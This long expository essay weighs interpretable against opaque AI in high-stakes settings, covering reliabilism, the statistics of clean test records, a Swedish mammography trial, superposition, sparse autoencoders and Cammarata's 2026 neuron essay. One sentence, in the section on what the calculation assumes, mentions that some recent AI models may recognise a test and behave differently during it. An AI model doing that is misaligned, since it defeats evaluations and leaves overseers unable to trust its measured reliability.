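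In their 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues propose making interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions. They would allow exceptions when a model is 100 per cent accurate, when nobody needs a reason, or when building an interpretable model is impractical. Their example of 100 per cent accuracy is finding lesions in medical images, which seems optimistic. A mammogram network that misses three of 30 cancers doesn't meet that standard, so it would have to qualify under one of the other exceptions.

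Such a law would also have to specify who looks for the interpretable model and how hard they must look. A company has little reason to search for a free rival to its own product. A failed search is weak evidence that no such model exists, and even a CORELS certificate covers only rule lists built from the conditions it was given. The law would also need to define "equally well". If a country screens a million women and 6,000 of them have cancer, a model with a detection rate two percentage points lower misses cancer in 120 more women, although a small trial might not detect the difference.

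### Whether insisting on interpretability costs lives

The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate models put patients at risk. If an opaque network finds 27 of the 30 cancers at a hospital each year and a readable one finds 24, choosing the readable one would leave three more women a year with a missed cancer. Rudin's law would not require that choice, since it bars an opaque model only when a readable one is equally good. London's objection applies to people who would give up accuracy, as the pneumonia team did.

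Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend giving up some accuracy for interpretability. They point out that patients benefit only if doctors respond well to a model's output. Studies of "algorithm aversion" have found that people reject good advice from algorithms, especially when they are experts themselves, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or regard it as opaque. If the radiologists wrongly dismissed six of the opaque network's 27 correct alerts but only two of the readable network's 24, the hospital would find 21 cancers with the opaque network and 22 with the readable one. These figures are invented, but they show how radiologists' responses can determine which network finds more cancers.

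Accuracy also matters less for some uses than for others. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. They add that if enough doctors refuse to use opaque systems, designers have a reason to build interpretable ones, even if the refusal comes from prejudice.

That last argument may give designers a reason to build interpretable models, but it doesn't show that the doctors are right, and they might change their minds after a few years of good results. Patients may also have other priorities. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study of citizens' juries whose members cared less about interpretability in healthcare than elsewhere. In January 2023, they also wrote that even very accurate medical AI had not yet been shown to benefit patients, but randomised trials in breast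 screening have since begun to provide such evidence.

Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque systems, and London's phrase concerns only a blanket preference for simple ones. They mainly disagree about what to do before anyone has measured the effect on patients. A hospital with two such networks could reduce uncertainty about that effect by comparing how many cancers its radiologists find with each.

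## The case for trusting systems on tested reliability

A hospital could choose between two neural networks by comparing how many cancers its radiologists find with each, without anyone knowing how either one works. Some researchers and philosophers think this kind of evidence is enough. They argue that an opaque system can earn trust the way a new drug does, by doing well in careful tests, and that requiring an explanation as well would mostly keep good systems out of use.

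### People who cannot explain their own judgements

In a 2018 interview with Wired, Hinton said it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on an explanation of how each AI system works, because people can't explain most of what they do either. An employer choosing between candidates relies partly on things she can measure and partly on gut feeling, and if pressed for her reasons she has to make up a story. A network that recognises pedestrians may have learned a billion numbers, and if a few simple rules could do the same job, programmers would have written them long ago. Hinton wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance instead, using experiments to find out whether a system is biased or whether a self-driving car is likely to kill fewer people than a human driver.

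John Zerilli and colleagues make a more detailed version of the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) summarises them as rejecting two assumptions: that medical AI must meet a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A judge explains a sentence by giving her aims and considerations, without describing what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues would therefore ask machines for the same kind of explanation rather than an account of their internal workings. Their position is milder than Hinton's because they still ask for some explanation.

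The comparison with people shows that opacity alone can't disqualify a system, unless it also disqualifies most experts. But it doesn't show that a good record is always enough, since we sometimes require more than that from people too. A judge whose verdicts are nearly always right still has to give reasons, partly so that the losing side has something to appeal against.

People and networks also fail differently. A radiologist with a blind spot for one kind of tumour harms only her own patients, and a colleague who reads the same images may catch her mistakes. If a hundred hospitals use the same network, they all share its blind spots. We may therefore reasonably ask for more evidence about the network than about any one radiologist, even if both are equally accurate and equally opaque.

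### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London, who coined the phrase "lethal prejudice", defends tested reliability by contrasting medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows nearly all the relevant causes, and her theory is good enough to predict what will happen if she changes the design. Doctors rarely know that much. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

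Medicine also has a poor record when doctors trust explanations more than tests. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop a large trial early because people taking them were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those on placebo. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, though nearly all of them had a plausible mechanism.

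London draws a different lesson from the asthma case. Like Caruana, he thinks the model correctly forecast deaths under standard care, and he adds that it could have helped doctors find other patients who needed more aggressive treatment. The mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home, a use nobody had tested. London would permit each system only for the decisions on which it has proved accurate. He also wants trials comparing each system with standard care before hospitals adopt it, and audits afterwards.

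This is a good answer to people who think that doctors normally understand why their treatments work. But the analogy with drugs has limits. A company can change a network overnight, whereas a lithium tablet contains the same substance as it did fifty years ago. Doctors also know roughly what kinds of harm a drug can do and which organs to monitor. It is harder to know what to check in a network, as the asthma case showed.

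### Computational reliabilism

The most developed philosophical defence of this position, like Humphreys' definition of opacity, was originally about computer simulations. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) draw on reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too, but we can't expect the same after a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

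Computational reliabilism applies reliabilism to computers. Suppose a person believes a claim about a simulation's results because the simulation produced them. If the simulation is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy, then the belief is justified, even if the person does not know how the simulation reached those results.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, so it would be of little use to a hospital, which has to decide in advance which systems to believe. Durán and Formanek therefore add that researchers must be able to give reasons for thinking a method is reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons.

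They consider verification and validation the strongest. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, for instance that rounding errors stay small and nobody has entered the wrong data. Validation compares the results with real-world measurements.

Robustness analysis means looking for results that very different models share. Durán and Formanek's example is two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individuals and their contacts, and the other represented populations linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, which is some reason to trust the timing. It infected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population in the second simulation, because that simulation left out much of the structure of people's contacts.

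A technique's track record is also evidence of its reliability. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed, so if a technique is well established, that is some evidence that it works. But a technique that has worked well in one field may do badly in another.

The last source of reliability is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether its results fall within a believable range. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak source by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic, though climate scientists have to rely on it where validation data are scarce. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source adds.

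Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine using an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its dose is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation. They acknowledge that the four indicators need some adjustment because a learning system is not a simulation.

A weather simulation starts from written equations, so a programmer can verify the program against them. Nobody has written equations for what a tumour looks like, so a programmer can verify that the training code does what it should, but not that the trained network correctly carries out a known method for finding cancer. Robustness analysis is weaker too, since networks of different designs may agree only because they learned from the same flawed records. The case for trusting the network therefore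 depends mostly on validation, and on how well the test cases represent future patients.

### When high accuracy is not enough

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three broad types: technical performance, connection to scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by a wider community. He stresses that reliability is a tendency to get things right over a suitable range of cases, so a good record is evidence of reliability but is not the same thing.

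Durán uses a notorious study to explain why reliability requires more than technical performance. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs and reported that it could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán treats as about 95 per cent accuracy, although the two measures differ. As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with shuffled labels, and its accuracy fell to about 48 per cent. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network or the surrounding science connects crime to the shape of a mouth.

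A defender of testing could answer that this was a bad test. The shuffled labels showed that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it could have been a difference in how they were taken. Testing the network on new photographs from a single source would have been a better check. Still, somebody had to know enough about crime and photography to suspect the result, so the example supports Durán's view that interpreting a test score requires background knowledge.

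Scrutiny by other scientists mattered in a more successful case. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers using a system from the company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment. Others objected that it might weaken the body's defences against viruses, and the two sides argued over which patients could safely take it. Once randomised trials had found that the drug reduced deaths among people in hospital, it hardly mattered how the system had identified it.

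### Whether the indicators need transparency after all

Durán and Jongsma argue against looking for transparency. Suppose a hospital can't understand a network A, so it uses a second program P to show which features of an image affected A's score. The hospital must then trust that P describes A correctly. But P is also a complicated program that nobody can follow in full, so the hospital has only moved the problem from A to P.

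The argument counts against adding a second program to explain a black box, a practice Rudin also opposes, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly. The three rules for predicting rearrest need no second program, because a lawyer can apply them by hand.

Computational reliabilism faces a similar regress. If a hospital relies on a validation method, it should have reasons to think that method reliable, and those reasons will depend on further methods. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit they cannot say where the chain ends. In practice, people stop at methods that have held up through a great deal of use, such as ordinary statistics. But someone who looks inside a network can also stop at an interpretation method that has passed enough tests.

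Durán and Jongsma suggest adding transparency to the list of indicators, and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, agree with Alvarado that the indicators can reduce the demand for transparency but cannot remove it, and they expect some sensitive uses to require an explanation on moral grounds.

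### Which cases the rate covers

A reliability rate always refers to some class of cases, and the choice of class can change whether a system counts as reliable. Suppose a mammogram network finds 90 per cent of cancers overall, but 95 per cent in women with ordinary breast tissue and 70 per cent in women with dense tissue, who have a fifth of the cancers. A woman with dense tissue could correctly be told that the network is 90 per cent reliable or that it is 70 per cent reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Stefan Buijsman, quoted in Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), argues that we can't say how reliable a process is until we have a method for choosing the range of cases.

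The natural method is to use the narrowest class with enough data, which here means telling the woman 70 per cent. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. A hospital with 30 cancers a year would have only six in dense tissue, and perhaps one in a woman under 50 with dense tissue who was scanned on an unusual machine. Testers also have to know which divisions matter. They can report separate results for dense tissue because radiologists know that it hides tumours. If the network does badly on images with a feature that nobody has identified, testers won't know to report those results separately. Opacity therefore makes reliability harder to establish, even for people who care about nothing else.

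Schmidt and Blatt add that the rate should cover the user as well as the machine. They describe a rescue robot that labels objects in its camera images, for instance "door, 100%". A novice may wrongly take this to mean that the object is certainly a door, while an experienced operator looks again, knowing that the software sometimes gives such scores to things that aren't doors. The whole process that leads to the user's belief has to be reliable, so a test of the software alone can't settle whether a particular group of users should rely on it.

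Humphreys raised a different worry, that an error rate counts all errors equally. A program that matches faces for the police might almost always be right but still place an innocent person at the scene of a murder. He called such errors statistically insignificant but serious, and thought a single one could be reason to stop regarding the program as reliable.

Durán answers partly by separating random errors from systematic ones. If the serious error does not recur when people rerun the program under similar conditions, they may treat it as bad luck and keep their opinion of the program. This test is little help with a typical image classifier, which normally gives the same image the same score every time. All its errors recur when people rerun it on the same images, including errors on images that may never turn up again in use.

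His treatment of systematic errors is more useful. He traces them to reliability indicators that were inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, and nobody had checked whether the system could tell her prescriptions from theirs. Regulators can also address much of Humphreys' worry by setting a separate and much lower limit for serious errors, though showing that a system stays within that limit takes far more testing.

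### How much a clean record proves

The amount of testing can be calculated. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

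```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. A system that makes a million decisions a year could pass this test and still fail a thousand times. A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7/3,000, or roughly one in 630.

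Only women who have cancer can show how often a network misses it. Suppose a network screens 3,000 women and misses no cancers. At the rate of 30 cancers in 5,000 women, 18 of those women have cancer, so the upper bound on the share of cancers that the network misses is about 15 per cent. It is easy to count all 3,000 women by mistake, which would put the bound at one in a thousand. To bring the bound that low, the network would have to find all the cancers in about 500,000 women.

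Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

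Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, a test with a good chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 120 deaths and the cars in about 96. Over far fewer miles, a 20 per cent difference could easily be luck.

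Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate. But a car that is good at avoiding minor collisions could still be bad at handling the rare situations that kill people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Large fleets have since made the smaller mileage totals realistic. The driverless taxi company Waymo announced in 2025 that its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver.

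### What the calculation assumes

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If a tester uses ten images from each of 300 women, and the network tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 trials provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones would. The bound is then about one in a hundred. The same problem arises with test miles when a fleet drives the same few streets every day.

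The conditions also have to stay the same, including the mix of easy and hard cases. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 began to break up about 37 seconds after launch and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had worked properly on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and a number measuring its horizontal speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Successful Ariane 4 flights, however many there were, could not have put an upper limit on the risk of that failure. Testers of some recent AI models also have to consider whether the model can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

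Finally, the system must not change. Records from 3,000 trials of one version are not direct evidence about the next. As with Hinton's family-tree network, changing the weights to fix one fault can cause others, so an update that helps a network find tumours in dense tissue may make it miss tumours elsewhere that it used to find. An update therefore puts the whole record in doubt. Waymo's 100 million miles, for instance, were driven by many versions of its software.

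How much this matters depends on how hard it is to repeat the test. A company can run a new version on a stored set of images in an afternoon, and if its engineers did not use those images to develop the update, the 3/n bound applies to the new version as well. Road miles are harder to reuse, because a car that brakes a second earlier changes what everyone around it does next. A clinical trial that follows patients for years takes the longest to replace. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI submit a plan in advance for the changes they intend to make and how they will test them. This avoids a full review for every update, but the company's tests still have to be good enough to catch a new fault.

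Users also can't tell how or why an update has changed the system's behaviour, a problem Hatherley (2025) calls update opacity in *A Moving Target in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Suppose a radiologist has learned over a year that the network is poor at judging scars from old operations, so she checks those images herself. An update makes it better on scars but worse on small calcium specks. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but she is still checking the scars and trusting it on the specks, so the hospital may miss more cancers than before. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this kind of loss in experiments in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), and proposed that developers also measure how often a new version makes mistakes where the old one did not.

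### A randomised trial of an opaque network

The strongest test of an opaque network in ordinary medical use so far is probably MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, a commercial network called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the network also marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations.

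Screening found cancer in 338 women in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per thousand. False alarms were almost equally common, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent of women. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings.

Finding more cancers does not prove that a screening service is better, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, those found between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous, and many are tumours that screening missed. The researchers reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI group had 82 interval cancers, or 1.55 per thousand women, and the control group had 93, or 1.76 per thousand.

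| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women correctly given a clear result, among those without cancer | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that a rate up to 20 per cent higher would count as no worse. So the trial showed that screening with the network was not meaningfully worse by this measure and took radiologists much less work, but it did not establish that using the network prevents interval cancers.

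For Hinton and London, this is close to an ideal case. Nobody could say in medical terms why the network gave an image a 9 or a 10, but the trial could compare patients' outcomes under the two procedures without that explanation. It assigned women to the two groups at random, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the results. It also tested the radiologists and the network together, as Schmidt and Blatt recommend.

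The result has limits. A radiologist looked at every image, so the trial does not directly support letting a network send out all-clear results by itself. The researchers used one network, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. They did not record the women's ethnicity, so they could not check whether the network worked equally well across ethnic groups. The trial was also too small and too short to show whether fewer women died. The main result appeared more than three years after the women had their mammograms, and by then the makers of Transpara had released newer versions.

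### What reliability leaves undecided

After the trial, somebody still has to weigh missed tumours against false alarms and unnecessary treatment. Radiologists using the network found 68 cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 45 without it. Only some of these would have become dangerous, but doctors usually treat them all. A woman might reasonably want to know how likely she is to have an operation she does not need, and a health service has to decide how many unnecessary operations to accept.

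Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability can't answer such questions. They imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never become ill. Both groups could say that they put safety first, and both could believe the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable result justifies a doctor in believing it but not, by itself, in acting on it.

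Durán and Jongsma apply the same distinction to patients' choices. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients live may put a harsh treatment first, even for a patient who would rather have fewer months with less pain. They blame the lack of choice and not the system's opacity, since the system could list several treatments with their side effects. They are right that nobody needs to understand the weights for this, but the patient does need to know that the system ranks treatments by length of life, and the company has to disclose that.

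Moral judgement is also needed earlier, to decide what counts as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required success rate depends on what is at stake. If the rescue robot mistakes a cupboard for a door one time in fifty, that may be acceptable in a training exercise but not in a building where police suspect a bomb. The robot's error rate is the same in both places, so more testing will not show what rate to accept.

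Hinton's standard for self-driving cars, that they should kill fewer people than human drivers do, is one such limit. It seems sensible, but it covers only total deaths. A new car might halve the number of road deaths while doubling the number of cyclists killed. A test can reveal this if the testers count cyclists separately. People then have to decide whether to allow the car on the road and justify their decision to cyclists.

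## The case that learned representations can be read

Testers can report separate results for cyclists, or for women with dense breast tissue, only if they already suspect that those groups matter. If people could read what a network has learned, they might find out which groups to check before the network harmed anyone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to make this possible by working out what a trained network's units and connections compute, as Hinton did for a few units of his family-tree network.

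Optimists in this field think networks are opaque because our tools are poor, much as living cells were before good microscopes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagrees. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes him as saying in October 2024 that he did not think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they might get some interesting clues.

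### Features as directions

For any given input, each unit in a layer has a level of activity, so the layer's state is a list of numbers. The state of a layer with two units is a point on a plane, and the state of a layer with 5,000 units is a point in a 5,000-dimensional space. Researchers call this space the layer's activation space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as calcium specks in an image or Arabic in a text. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that a stronger feature moves the point further in that direction. To measure the feature, one multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. This operation is the dot product, which also recovered John from Smolensky's grid.

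If every direction ran along the axis of a single unit, usually called a neuron, people could read a network one neuron at a time. For years, most neurons seemed far too hard to interpret for this. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things.

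### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent many features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts.

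Suppose a layer with two units has to keep track of features A, B, C, D and E. Training gives them directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.31 for neighbours such as A and B and −0.81 for features two corners apart, such as A and C. If several features are present, their contributions add up:

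| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose the next layer ignores any reading of 0.31 or less. It then gives correct results when A is present alone or with B. But when A and C are present, it misses both and detects B, which is absent. Researchers call this kind of error "interference".

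How much interference matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more are present on 81 per cent of inputs. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, two or more are present on about one input in a thousand. Half of the possible pairs cause errors, so the network makes an error on roughly one input in 2,000. In return, it can track five features instead of two. This trade is worthwhile because the features are sparse, meaning that they are usually absent.

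Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 in size, so a layer that size can hold many more than 1,000 features with little overlap between any two.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a spectrum between these extremes, with separate dimensions for the most common and most important features and more overlap for rarer ones. The toy network experiments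 don't show how much superposition there is in networks that people use.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, someone who wants to read it has to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for them. It converts a layer's activity x into a longer list f of candidate features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

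```
f    = ReLU(W x + b)         (how strongly each feature is present)
x̂    = D f + c               (the rebuilt activity)
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ     (what training tries to make small)
```

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of D has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises using many features or activating them strongly. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two.

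The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. The autoencoder could rebuild the activity that A causes from B and E, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. Using A itself takes a strength of only 1, so the penalty favors A. The penalty can also favor the wrong feature. When A and C are both present, the activity is exactly what B would cause at a strength of 0.62, so B alone gives the lowest total strength. The autoencoder therefore makes the same mistake as the network's next layer, and the method depends on such cases being rare.

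The features come without names, so a researcher labels each one by collecting the inputs on which it is strongest and looking for what they have in common. For large networks, a language model usually does the labeling. In *understanding and steering llama 3*, the company Goodfire describes how it trained an autoencoder on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and generated the labels automatically. It then changed the strength of features while the model was writing and looked at how the text changed.

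That second step matters because a label based on examples shows only that the feature and the property occur together. If a direction in a mammogram network carries information about calcium specks, removing it should lower the scores of images with specks and barely affect the others. If nothing changes, the network may not be using the feature.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They extracted about 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A person then rated, on a scale up to 14, how well he could explain the neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, and the median feature scored 12. Strengthening the Arabic feature made the model write Arabic. After this result, many researchers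 stopped studying neurons and trained autoencoders instead.

### Problems with autoencoders

An autoencoder never rebuilds a layer's activity perfectly, and replacing the activity with the rebuilt version makes a language model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the damaged model would typically do no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate is for one autoencoder, and tracing a computation through a network requires one at each of several layers. Bushnaq also explained that published results made the damage look small because an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even nine in ten, and still raise the average error by only a fraction of a point.

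Simpler methods often do as well as sparse autoencoders or better. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering them.

Researchers trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights, and many of the resulting features still had plausible labels. The summary scores commonly used to grade features often did not distinguish the random networks from trained ones. One suggested explanation is that text already contains many overlapping sparse features, which a random network largely preserves. For example, Arabic letters produce different activity from Latin ones even in an untrained network.

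This means that a convincing label can describe the text instead of the network, though the same researchers thought that some features of trained networks clearly came from learning. Interventions are better evidence, since strengthening an "Arabic" feature in a random network would not make it write Arabic. Researchers should probably also routinely compare trained networks with random ones.

### Cammarata's essay

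In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers should never have abandoned neurons. He had helped persuade them to do so by co-authoring the 2020 paper that introduced the cat-and-car neuron and by founding a project at OpenAI that could explain very few neurons. He now says that he and others misread the evidence.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February. Goodfire gains if customers believe networks are readable, so outside checks of the claim are especially valuable.

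Cammarata went back to the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, which he had seen hundreds of times, and looked for a single thing they might share. He decided that the neuron detects a V shape, like the outline of a cat's face or the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Almost any two pictures have something in common, so the V-shape reading needs to be tested on other images like these.

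Cammarata also takes back a claim about a circuit that he and the researcher Chris Olah had found in the same network. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across a group of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from those neurons, but Cammarata says that no later neuron does. He knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

Cammarata's most substantial evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under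 superposition, one would instead expect each neuron in a smaller network to represent more unrelated things.

That is a real problem for superposition as an account of this network. It's weaker evidence about other networks, and it depends on a judgement about what is easy to interpret. (OpenAI's weight-sparse models also became more readable through changes to how people built them, though at a far higher cost.)

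### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata has another explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, for most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture of things.

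Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron have a connection that observers haven't noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses turned out to contain words with "pr" in them. Cammarata concludes that observers often call a neuron polysemantic because they have not yet found a good explanation for it.

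The two accounts have different consequences for reading a network. With superposition, unrelated things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so a reader who knows one of the neuron's functions learns nothing about the others. With recursive generalisation, each function grew out of an earlier one, so knowing the earlier function gives a reader some idea where to look for the later one.

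But a researcher who is free to add small steps can nearly always find a chain that connects a neuron's different uses, even if the mixture is arbitrary. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata has done, partly guards against this. Predicting a neuron's next new use before it appears would be a better safeguard.

### What 1.7, 70 and 90 per cent measure

Press reports of the essay set three percentages side by side, and it is tempting to read them as progress on one scale.

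| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that passed OpenAI's most generous automated test |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a model then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word. A neuron counted only if those predictions were fairly accurate, so a neuron with one clear meaning could fail because GPT-4 described it badly. The newer figures instead measure how many meanings a neuron has, and they come from much better AI tools.

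The 90 per cent figure also uses a different unit. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles, so a neuron with two jobs may become two poles with one job each. And Qwen3-32B is a much newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz, who admires the work, says the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

The 70 per cent figure is the most useful for comparison because the model is the same. Its sampling error is only about four points either way, which is smaller than the uncertainty in deciding what counts as one meaning.

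Cammarata estimates that another 7 per cent or so of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained, but he says these numbers depend on the threshold for counting weak activity. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activity in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early readers wanted one.

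### Nanda's objections

Some reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were mostly calmer. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch.

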